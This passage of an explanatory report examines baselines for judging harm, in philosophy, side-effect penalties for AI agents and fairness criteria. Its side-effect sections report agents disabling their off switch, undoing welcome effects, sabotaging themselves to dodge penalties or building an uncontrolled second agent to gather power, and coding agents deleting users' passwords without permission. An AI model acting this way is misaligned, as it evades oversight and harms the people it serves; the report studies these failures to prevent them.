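| Alice doesn't give Bob a present of clubs | No | Yes | No |
| Alice, a clerk, keeps clubs that Bob has paid for | No | Yes | Yes |
| A doctor slows Bob's illness but can't stop it | Yes | No | No |

Most people would say that Alice harms Bob by stealing the clubs and by keeping the ones he has paid for, and that nobody harms him in the other two cases. The "worse than before" baseline wrongly implies that the clerk's refusal does no harm, because Bob had no clubs before or after it, and that the doctor is to blame for the illness. It still has defenders, including Unruh, whose doctoral thesis makes it one part of a larger account of harm and argues that it is more plausible than "worse than otherwise".

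"Worse than otherwise" is the more popular view. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) defends a version in which an event is harmful overall if the person would have been better off in the closest possible world where it didn't happen. This gives the wrong answer about the theft, because Bob would have lost his clubs to Eve anyway, and about the present, because Bob would have been happier with it. The theft case is a worry for impact rules because a company whose product does damage could argue that a competitor was about to launch one just as bad, so its own product made no difference against this baseline.

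Nobody has found a repair that everyone accepts. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, reports that pre-emption has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the idea of harm, but defends a modified comparison instead. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that Hanna's defence fails because people bring unspoken views about well-being to these cases, while the account is supposed to be neutral between such views. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, says the mistake is to judge every act by the same criterion when only some of the alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. If either De Villiers-Botha or Thieme is right, comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise is not enough, and somebody has to judge what matters in the case.

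"Worse than entitled" gives the expected answer in every row, but only because the cases specify who owned the clubs and who had paid for them. It also has trouble when someone is hurt by getting exactly what they were due. Richens and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the standard guidelines and gives a patient the recommended drug, which causes a fatal allergic reaction. The doctor did no harm relative to the recommended treatment, even though the patient might have lived without the drug.

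### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues define harm in a way that lets the user choose the baseline. When the possible outcomes can be listed, the definition is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y = y\* under ā | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action someone took, x the circumstances and y the outcome. The default action, ā, is the baseline. U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected, and the sum runs over every outcome y\* that might have followed the default action. The loss for each of these outcomes is how much better off the person would have been, or zero if they would have been no better off. The harm is the average of these losses, weighted by how likely each alternative outcome was, given what actually happened.

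Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, 800 survive under either treatment, since half of the 400 whom treatment 1 doesn't help recover anyway. But treatment 2 kills about 100 people who would have lived without it, while treatment 1 kills nobody. With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, the expected harm per patient is 0.1 for treatment 2 and zero for treatment 1. Treatment 2 makes up for its 100 extra deaths by saving 400 people who would have died, compared with 300 for treatment 1. The two treatments are therefore equal under a rule about the average survival rate but not under one about harm to individuals.

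The definition can be used like the side-effect penalties for agents, by subtracting a weighted measure of harm from the measure of benefit. Richens and colleagues tried this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from clinical trials, with a zero dose as the default. They could cut the expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the effect by choosing a dose below the one with the greatest average effect.

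This precision requires a causal model of how the treatment works, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Suppose a trial shows that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive. Those rates are consistent with a treatment that kills nobody who would have lived without it, and also with one that kills 200 such people in every 1,000. Researchers need the model to choose between these possibilities, so their estimate of harm is only as good as the model.

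The formula also leaves its user to choose the default, which is the hardest decision. Suppose a doctor neglects to treat a patient, who dies. If the default is no treatment, the harm is zero, because the doctor did what the default specifies. If the default is treatment 1, which the guidelines might require, there is a 60% chance that the patient would have lived, so the harm is 0.6. Richens and colleagues think this flexibility is an advantage, since no default suits every question. They are probably right, but two people can then apply the formula to the same data and still disagree about whether the doctor did any harm.

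Choosing a default action leaves open what to assume about other people. Richens and colleagues count Alice's theft of Bob's clubs as harm by holding Eve's behaviour fixed. Eve did not in fact steal the clubs, so Bob would still have them if Alice hadn't taken them. They also discuss a case in which Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. Alice has killed someone who would have lived if Eve's behaviour is held fixed, but has spared him a worse death if it isn't. Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed for the theft but not for the shooting, although a theft that prevents a larger theft has the same causal structure as the shooting. Since the facts about who caused what can't determine which comparison to use, a rule-writer has to specify whether the baseline includes what other people would have done.

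### Threats and offers

The same choice arises in deciding whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Hale imagined a driver who asks a pedestrian for a thousand dollars in return for taking care not to hit him. This has the form of an offer, but most people would call it a threat because the driver already has a duty to take care.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made baselines central to the study of coercion in a 1969 essay. On his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone who acts in a certain way worse off than they would be in the normal, expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they had come to expect, but is only making them a poorer offer.

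What is normal may also be wrong. Suppose a slave-owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does an extra task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick counted it as a threat, so he used the moral baseline here. In another of his cases, a dealer who usually sells an addict a drug for $20 refuses to sell it unless the addict also does something disagreeable. Nozick called this a threat too, but he compared it with the usual sale, which nobody thinks the dealer owes the addict. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* notes this shift between baselines.

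Nozick's verdicts seem right, and a philosopher can reach them by changing baselines from case to case, but someone who has to obey a rule needs to know the baseline beforehand. If a search company tells a shop to pay or lose its place at the top of the results, the shop will compare the proposal with its usual ranking, and the company will answer that nobody is entitled to a ranking.

### Questions to answer before choosing

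A rule-writer who can answer the following questions will usually find that one kind of baseline suits the rule better than the others.

1. Is the rule meant to limit what the system does, or to secure a result for the people affected? The world without the system suits the first purpose. A normative baseline suits the second, but it may hold a developer responsible for problems that the system didn't cause.
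2. Who relies on the present distribution, and what would they lose if it changed? If hardly anyone does, the main argument for a status-quo baseline is that it is easy to measure. That can be reason enough for a small pilot, but it is a poor reason to lock in the allocation of housing.
3. Where did the present distribution come from? If an earlier version of the same system produced it, a status-quo baseline will leave out the earlier version's effects.
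4. What would other people have done without the system? The rule should specify whether a developer may point to a competitor's product, or to the officials' old habits, as an excuse.
5. Does anyone have a claim to a particular result, through a law, a contract or a professional duty? If so, a rule without a normative baseline may record a failure to deliver it as no change. If nobody has an agreed claim, the rule-writer needs to establish who has the authority to decide what people are owed.
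6. What evidence will be available? Records are enough for last year's shares. The world without the system calls for a comparison group or a causal model, and a need-based baseline calls for a survey of need that includes people who never applied.
7. Does the baseline stay fixed, or does it move each year?

The answers may point to different baselines for different parts of a rule. For example, the city might use the normative baseline to set N's eventual share at 55%, based on need, and the status-quo baseline to keep any district's share from moving by more than ten points a year, so that builders and households elsewhere have time to adjust. N's share would then go from 20% to 30%, 40%, 50% and finally 55%.

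## Setting the baseline in a side-effect penalty

An agent with a side-effect penalty chooses actions that lose it as few points as possible, so a poor baseline may lead it to do damage it would otherwise have no reason to do.

Researchers found most of the problems between 2016 and 2021, usually in simulated worlds a few squares wide. Researchers who now test language-model agents tend to compare an agent's actions with what the user allowed, which avoids some of these problems but creates others.

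### Sushi and a vase

Researchers have proposed three baselines for agents. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent was switched on. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues used two conveyor belts to show how these baselines differ. One carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square elsewhere in the restaurant, and taking the sushi off the belt doesn't slow it down. With a starting-state baseline, eaten sushi counts as a deviation, so the agent takes the plate before the customer can eat. This is interference, which means blocking a change the agent did not cause so that the world stays near its baseline. With either inaction baseline, the customer eats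 the sushi in the baseline world too, so the agent has no reason to take it.

A conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. An inaction baseline is the world in which the agent does nothing, where the vase breaks. Saving the vase therefore moves the agent away from its baseline, and it can return by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own effects, including those people wanted.

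On both belts, the agent can save an object from destruction by lifting it off. Doing so is the agent's task on the vase's belt and interference on the other, only because somebody asked for the vase to be saved.

### The vase in numbers

Suppose, as in Krakovna and colleagues' version, that a run lasts 20 steps and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The other figures are invented. If nobody moves the vase, it breaks at step 5. The agent can take the vase off at step 1. If it then puts the vase straight back, the vase breaks at step 7.

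The deviation measure covers three states: vase on the belt, vase off the belt and vase broken. The agent can bring about all three while the vase is whole, but only the last once it breaks. A world with a whole vase therefore differs from one with a broken vase in two of the three states, so the deviation is 2/3. With a weight of 3, the agent loses 2 points at every step where the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other.

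| What the agent does | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | −32 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and keeps it off | 50 | 18 | about 48 |
| Takes it off and puts it back | 22 | 46 | about 46 |

In the inaction baseline, the vase is broken from step 5 to step 20. An agent that keeps the vase whole loses 2 points at each of those 16 steps. An agent that saves the vase and then puts it back loses points only at steps 5 and 6. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses points once for each action that changes the vase's future. It loses about 2 points for saving the vase and would lose about 2 more for putting it back.

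Changing the weight doesn't solve the problem with the inaction baseline, because the vase still breaks. At any weight above zero, the agent scores higher by putting the vase back than by keeping it safe, and above 37.5 it scores highest by never touching it.

The result depends on the deviation measure, which here counts gains as well as losses. The rescue counts as a gain because a whole vase leaves the agent more options than a broken one. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize the rescue, so the agent would have no reason to undo it.

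### Measuring the distance

The measures that researchers compared all start from reachability, or how easily the agent could get from one state to another. Reachability from state x to state y is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all the policies it could follow. If γ is 1, R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y. If γ is slightly less than 1, slower routes count for less.

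The simplest measure is unreachability, which depends only on whether the agent can get from its actual state sₜ to the baseline state s′ₜ:

d = 1 − R(sₜ ; s′ₜ)

Its weakness is that it gives every irreversible action the maximum score of 1. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a box that blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it will stay permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Even after pushing it to the right, the agent can't return to the exact starting state, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Both pushes therefore score 1, and the agent takes the shorter route.

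Relative reachability solves this by considering every possible state s, and averaging how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max{0, R(s′ₜ ; s) − R(sₜ ; s)}

Here |S| is the number of states. Pushing the box into the corner puts many more states out of reach than pushing it to the right, so it scores higher.

Attainable utility replaces states with goals. Turner (2022) develops it at length in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, slightly changed, it is

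d = (1/|G|) Σ |V_g(s′ₜ) − V_g(sₜ)|

where G is a set of goals and V_g(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if g were its goal. An agent has a low score if it is about as able to pursue each of these other goals as it would have been in the baseline.

A designer who uses one of these formulas has already made some value judgements, even though the formulas look impartial. One is whether to count only losses, as relative reachability does, or all changes, as attainable utility does, though either measure can be written either way. Krakovna and colleagues tested this choice in a world where the agent could disable its own off switch. With an inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for all changes left it alone. An agent that stays switched on can do more, and a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize that gain.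 Counting all changes does, but it also penalizes improvements that people would welcome.

The designer must also decide how much each state or goal should matter. Suppose a room contains a vase, which is either whole or broken, and a chair, which can stand in any of ten places. That makes 20 states. If the agent breaks the vase, it loses access to ten of them, for a relative reachability score of 0.5. If it glues the chair to the floor, it loses access to 18 and scores 0.9. The agent would prefer to break the vase, only because the designer described the chair in more detail. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights and learning those weights from people, which would make the judgement explicit.

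### Testing the combinations

Krakovna and colleagues tried each baseline with each measure on the belts and the box. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 runs, and the researchers averaged the results of 20 repetitions. Each world had a score, hidden from the agent, from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best. With relative reachability and attainable utility, the agents learned to behave as follows.

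| World | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Takes the sushi | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Vase on a belt | Saves the vase | Puts it back, in most versions | Saves the vase |
| Box in the way | Takes the safe route | Takes the safe route | Takes the safe route |

Unreachability failed the box test with every baseline. It passed the sushi test even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never restore the starting state. The agent therefore received the maximum penalty whatever it did and had nothing to gain by taking the sushi.

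An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt, so those two worlds are mostly useful for finding which penalties create new problems. The box world, where the agent with no penalty scored 0, was the only one in which a penalty prevented damage that would otherwise have been routine.

The tests also favored the penalties. The researchers tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever gave the best hidden score. A designer who had such a score could train the agent on it directly. The researchers also gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Such a model is available for a grid of a few squares but for almost no other environment.

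### The open door and the red light

On these results, the stepwise inaction baseline looks best, and researchers generally thought so until 2020. Its main weakness is that it includes everything the agent did before its latest action. To count delayed damage, it needs inaction rollouts, which forecast what would happen with and without that action if the agent then did nothing more.

Lindner and colleagues object that these forecasts are a poor way to judge any action that makes sense only as part of a series. For example, an agent considering a jump has to assume that it will do nothing to control its landing.

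*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a subtler problem that remains with rollouts. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the forecast is based on it doing nothing afterwards. The penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close it. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the door never opens and the vase stays whole, so the agent does better if it closes the door.

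Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gives a more alarming case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent accelerates a car along a straight road, and the car then keeps its speed unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and braking later doesn't cancel that penalty. It would probably even get an extra penalty for stopping, since by then the default is to drive on.

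Shutting the door, braking, and putting the vase back on the belt are all forms of offsetting. They differ in whether the effect the agent undoes was the point of the task. The open door was only a side effect of going to the shop, but getting the vase off the belt was the task itself. The stepwise baseline removes the reason for all offsetting and the inaction baseline allows all of it, so neither separates the good kind from the bad.

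Naiff and Goel suggest that timing could help, because quick offsetting is usually harmless and often useful, while undoing something months later may hurt people who have since made plans around it. An agent could choose its actions in blocks and compare each block with doing nothing for the same period. It would then have a reason to shut the door within a block. But it could still put the vase back if it had time before the block ended, and it would have no reason to repair delayed damage from an earlier block.

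### Repairing the inaction baseline

Krakovna proposed keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. In the belt example, the designer could replace the single 50-point reward with 2.5 points for every step the vase is off the belt. An agent that kept the vase safe for all 20 steps would still earn 50 and lose 32, for a total of 18. An agent that put it back after one step would earn 2.5 and lose 4. The agent would then have no reason to offset, but an agent on its way to the shop would still have a reason to shut the door.

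This seems sensible, since a designer who wants the vase to stay whole should be able to specify that. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. States in which the task is complete can have bad side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore those effects. Some tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state to reward. The agent would also have a new reason to avoid being switched off, because in the example, an agent switched off after step 10 would miss out on 25 points of task reward.

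For cases where the designer can't change the reward in this way, Krakovna suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. After the agent is rewarded for moving the vase, the new baseline has the vase safely off the belt, so putting it back would count as damage. On the trip to the shop, the agent gets no reward until it arrives, so the baseline remains a house with its door shut. The method handles both cases, but only if rewards are rare and come at the right moments. If the designer also gave the agent a small reward for each step towards the shop, the baseline would restart with the door already open.

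Lindner and colleagues would prefer to draw a causal graph of the task and let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This matches the distinction people make, but someone has to know which effects cause which. Lindner and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know how to extend the approach to tasks without a clear goal.

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead reasoned that a broken vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. They therefore rewarded the agent for remaining able to carry out a future task, which was to reach a state drawn at random from all the states it might have to reach. This reward alone leads to interference, because a future task might involve the sushi, which gives the agent a reason to take it from the customer.

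They therefore added a second, imaginary agent that does nothing during the current task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both could have finished it. In a world without chance events, the credit for each task is

γ^max(n, n′)

where n is the number of steps the real agent would need and n′ is the number the imaginary one would need. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline world, n′ is infinite and the credit is zero whatever the real agent does. If the imaginary agent would need three steps and the real one only one, the credit is still γ³. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, without chance events, no policy can earn more of this credit than doing nothing, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

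In tests, the agent took the sushi every time without the imaginary agent and never with it. Both versions avoided all the side effects in a room with a vase, in the box world and in a puzzle with two boxes. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and a neural network that approximated it averaged 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty. That is a useful reduction, but the puzzle is a small grid world.

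The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events. Suppose a person walks into the room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person from breaking the vase in that 10% of cases, and should not break it itself in the other 90%. It could do both if it compared its actions with what this particular person was going to do, but not if it compared them with an average over all the possibilities. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how an agent could make the first comparison outside a simulation.

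The future-task method does not settle the choice of baseline. In deterministic worlds it gives the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, so it still relies on the task reward to prevent undesirable offsetting.

### Agents that tie their own hands

Another criticism is that these penalties make agents time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would give up reward now to restrict its own choices later.

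For example, suppose an agent's task requires it to accept keys that somebody will offer only once. The keys also open rooms unrelated to the task, so accepting them makes the agent more able to pursue other goals, and attainable utility gives it a 6-point penalty. Suppose the agent could first take a 1-point penalty to make itself permanently unable to enter those rooms. Accepting the keys would then add no further penalty, and its total would be 1 point instead of 6. The agent would have reduced its penalty by sabotaging itself, and people would be no safer unless the sabotage really was permanent.

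Stuart Armstrong (2020) concludes in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* that the penalty's time inconsistency comes from the deviation measure, not from the stepwise baseline restarting at every step. The measure depends on the best the agent could do under any policy open to it. Relative reachability and attainable utility both have this feature, so changing the baseline will not remove the inconsistency.

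A designer could describe the world more fully, so that "unable to enter the rooms" counts as a state like any other. The agent would then be formally consistent. But Armstrong points out that it could still steer its later self into a state where some actions are impossible, which has almost the same effect.

Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole. Most of these measures count only the agent's own abilities, so an agent that mustn't become more powerful can build a second agent, leave it uncontrolled, and let it gather the power instead. This gets around measures that penalise gains in ability, but not those that penalise only losses. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, however, it was the agents penalised only for losses that disabled the off switch.

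### When doing nothing is dangerous

An agent driving on a motorway can't safely do nothing, and Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) warn in *SafeLife 1.0* that a stepwise baseline might lead it to take its hands off the wheel. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that this baseline can also penalize too little. On a winding road, an agent that does nothing will crash at the next bend. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it.

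Going back to the ordinary inaction baseline doesn't always help. If the agent takes over from a human driver at speed, the car also crashes in the world where the agent does nothing from the start.

Researchers disagree about whether a baseline has to be safe. Lindner and colleagues think it should be a safe policy, perhaps one designed by experts, such as having a car stay in its lane and slow down. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues hold that a baseline only has to describe what happens by default. In their view, if doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent didn't cause it, so it isn't a side effect. They want the baseline to separate the agent's effects from everyone else's, and the task reward to make the agent do something useful.

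Krakovna and colleagues' view suits an agent that enters a world that already runs without it, like the one in the sushi restaurant. It is a poor fit for an agent that drives a car, because people have stopped steering and rely on the agent to do it. When an agent has a continuing duty like this, the designer should compare its actions with a competent handover or a controlled stop.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a side-effect penalty in a situation where somebody needs help. The experiment is based on a Chinese story about a boy, Sima Guang, who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. In one version of the experiment, a vat with a person inside stood on the agent's shortest route. An agent with no penalty smashed the vat to get past and so freed the person in 98.7% of runs.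 With a side-effect penalty, the agent left the vat whole in nearly all runs and freed the person in 0.3%. When a further term gave the agent credit for improving the other person's prospects, it freed the person in 99.8%.

The agent without a penalty had no incentive to rescue the person either, and it never did so in a layout where the rescue required a detour. But none of the three baselines would have given the penalised agent that incentive. The person is in the vat at the start and stays there if the agent does nothing, so all three baselines count a failure to rescue as no change.

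### Worlds that never repeat themselves

In some environments, even a tiny change soon has large effects. Whatever the agent does, the world will end up in a different state from the baseline, and the agent will incur a heavy penalty even for harmless actions. Lindner and colleagues argue that there may then be no penalty weight low enough to let the agent work and high enough to prevent real damage. The problem is worse for an agent that forecasts better, because it can foresee more of the irrelevant differences.

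Wainwright and Eckersley built their test environment, SafeLife, around this problem. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and some versions include cells that produce new life at random. To compare distributions instead of single states, the researchers let the world continue for another 1,000 steps after each run and recorded how often each kind of cell appeared in each place. They did the same for a world without the agent. Their measure is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a cell further takes more effort.

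A random patch that keeps regrowing looks much the same on average whether or not the agent walks through it, but a delicate pattern doesn't come back once the agent has crushed it. The method is somewhat noisy. Two runs in which no agent acted could differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. It is also slow, so Wainwright and Eckersley recommend it for judging an agent at the end of a run and leave open which baseline to use in training.

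The same approach makes sense for many real systems. An agent that manages a warehouse will change which lorry leaves at 10.04, and that should not matter. The designer can compare the distribution of delays with and without the agent, but must first decide that delays matter and that the order of the lorries does not.

### Whether people must specify what matters

Much of this research began with the hope that a general penalty would spare designers from listing everything an agent shouldn't break. Turner's results are the best evidence that it could. The penalty preserved the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, and even with randomly generated goals, the agent behaved cautiously and did its task. Turner also found that the method worked in SafeLife, which is much more complex than the environments with belts and boxes.

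In the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post, Armstrong objected that an agent needs to understand that killing a pedestrian is bad, while making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that a measure based on options would capture this difference, since hitting the pedestrian destroys more options. Koen Holtman then asked about a vehicle that must hit one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite views about how to compare these, and it is hard to see why a count of the vehicle's own lost options would match those views.

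Turner answered by separating two aims. Stopping an agent from seizing power may not require knowing what people value, because power helps with almost any goal. Avoiding every undesirable side effect does require that knowledge, because whether some effects are undesirable depends on people's values, as with cats and pigeons, and other effects are too far away to change the agent's options. Turner's example was a vase on the other side of the planet, which the agent could break without losing anything it would ever use.

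Krakovna agreed that designers would probably need some such knowledge, but thought that agents might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said it was probably impossible for an impact measure to be both "value agnostic" and useful.

Little disagreement remains about side effects in general. Random goals can protect things that the agent's designers forgot to mention, as long as those things affect what the agent can do. They can't determine how much a cat matters, and somebody still has to choose the collection they are drawn from. A more hopeful claim is that a penalty could limit an agent's power without any account of human values. That question is still open, but the problem of the second agent counts against the claim.

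### Side effects in language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents mostly compare what the agent did with a baseline of what the user allowed, instead of using the general measures. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an action overeager if the user did not authorise it, openly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads a file marked as sensitive. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files, including two junk files and the only copy of some live passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted the passwords.

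This baseline avoids several older problems. It doesn't require simulating a world without the agent. If a colleague edits a file while the agent is working, the edit isn't the agent's action, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it. An agent that has permission to move a vase has no reason to put it back.

Users rarely specify everything they allow. Qu and colleagues ran matching tasks with and without a passage that set out what the agent could touch. The coding agent Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the passage and 0.0% with it. They treat this as a warning to test designers, because an agent that has read the limits no longer has to work them out. The result also suggests that people writing instructions can prevent much of the problem with a few explicit sentences.

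Whether the software asks before acting mattered even more. OpenHands, which stops to ask whether to continue, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product that ran it. A company that wants fewer side effects may therefore reduce them more by changing the permission settings than by changing the model.

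A different form of offsetting arises in testing, because a test can examine either the final state or the record of actions. Chen and colleagues run their damage tests on the files as they stand when the agent finishes, so an agent that deleted a file and then restored it perfectly would pass. *Task Success Is Not Enough* instead checks every successful write against a list of permitted ones, so an agent that added a comment to the wrong support ticket and then removed it would have made two unauthorised writes. For files on one person's computer, checking the final state may be enough. Once other people can see a change, or an email has gone out, it is better to check the record, because reversing an action doesn't change what people have already read.

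Developers can also train agents on such rules. *RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for the outcome and subtracts points for each step that breaks a rule, such as changing a record without reading it first or repeating a request the system has just refused. On small administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes learned to do the job and break the rules. Agents trained with the penalty as well broke almost none and succeeded about as often. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth, but the small model rarely completed the tasks with or without it, so that result is weak evidence about capable agents.

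The formula is still a task reward minus a penalty, but the penalty uses a list of forbidden steps instead of a baseline state. Early researchers had hoped to avoid such lists. A list will miss whatever its writers didn't foresee, but a program can check it exactly, and the agent doesn't have to predict what the world would have been like in its own absence.

Exact checks matter because AI judges are poor at recognising side effects. *AgentHorizon* (2026) had models review long computer tasks and classify the mistakes. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of bad side effects, and no other model got above 12.1% on side effects. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a judge that noticed a mistake but gave it a different label counts as having failed. Even so, a company that needs to identify side effects shouldn't rely on a model to separate them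 from other errors. It would do better to log every write and compare it with a written list of permissions.

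## Choosing a fairness criterion by what it takes as given

People who adopt a fairness criterion often choose a baseline without noticing, whereas anyone who writes a side-effect penalty has to choose one openly, because the penalty can't be calculated without it. Most fairness criteria require a system to treat groups equally among people who are alike in some respect, and that respect is the baseline. For example, if a bank must approve the same share of the men and the women who would repay a loan, the rule takes people's ability to repay as given, whatever made repayment easier for some of them.

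### Four criteria

Suppose a court uses a model that gives each defendant a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of being arrested again within two years, and labels everyone above a cutoff "high risk". A group's base rate is the share of its members who are arrested again in that time.

Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, requires the court to label the same share of each group high risk. American employment regulators use a looser version, the four-fifths rule. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a group's selection rate counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. In the repair-grant city, district N's success rate was 81% of the rate elsewhere, so the city would narrowly pass.

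Equal error rates, or equalized odds, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same miss rate. The false positive rate is the share of defendants with no new arrest whom the court labels high risk. The miss rate is the share of defendants with a new arrest whom the court labels low risk.

A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 are arrested again, and likewise for every other score. The nearest equivalent for yes-or-no labels is equal precision across groups, where precision is the share of people labelled high risk who are arrested again.

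Counterfactual fairness means each person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. Checking this requires a causal model, because belonging to another group might also have changed where the person grew up or how often the police stopped them.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | What it takes as given | What it treats as something to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
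| Equal selection rates | Share labelled high risk | Who comes before the court | Any gap in labels, even one that matches a real gap in behaviour |
| Equal error rates | Share labelled high risk, among people with the same recorded outcome | Recorded outcomes and base rates | Mistakes that fall more heavily on one group |
| Calibration | Share with a new arrest, among people with the same score | Recorded outcomes, base rates and any gap in error rates | Scores that mean different things in different groups |
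| Counterfactual fairness | Each person's prediction, whatever group they had belonged to | The causal model, and any qualifications that group membership didn't affect | Every difference the causal model traces to group membership, including differences in qualifications |

A rule-writer can also require equal selection only among people who are alike on some chosen factor. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, give the example of comparing Black and white applicants who earn similar salaries. Such a rule takes salaries as given, so it will not detect inequality in selection that results from unequal pay.

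### How unequal base rates lead to unequal errors

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk score was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that because high-risk scores were equally accurate for both groups, unequal error rates were unavoidable.

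The proof takes a few lines. Let a group have *n* members and a base rate *p*, so *pn* of them have a new arrest. If the miss rate is *m*, the court correctly labels (1 − *m*)*pn* people high risk. If precision is *v*, each correct label comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*n* people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate:

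FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless precision is 100% or the court detects nobody.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with a base rate of 50% in A and 25% in B. In both groups, precision is 75% and the court detects 60% of the people who will have a new arrest. In A, 300 of the court's 400 labels are correct, so it wrongly labels 100 of the 500 people with no new arrest, or 20%. In B, 150 of its 200 labels are correct, so it wrongly labels 50 of the 750 people with no new arrest, or 6.7%.

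The court can equalize any two of the three rates, but the remaining one will differ.

| What the court equalizes | Precision (A, B) | Detection rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detection | 75%, 75% | 60%, 60% | 20%, 6.7% |
| Precision and false positives | 75%, 75% | 20%, 60% | 6.7%, 6.7% |
| Detection and false positives | 75%, 50% | 60%, 60% | 20%, 20% |

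In the middle row, the court must miss 400 of the 500 people in A who will be arrested again. In the bottom row, it must wrongly label 100 more people in B, which helps nobody in A. Chouldechova found a similar problem in the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Matching the groups on both precision and false positive rate would have raised the miss rate for Black defendants to about 70%. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let precision differ, perhaps by using different cutoffs for different groups.

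These gaps matter because of how courts use the labels. If a high-risk label means 30 days in jail and a low-risk label means none, people who are not arrested again would spend an average of six days in jail in group A and two in group B. If a high-risk label instead led to a place on a support programme, the same gap would favour group A.

### The three-way impossibility theorem

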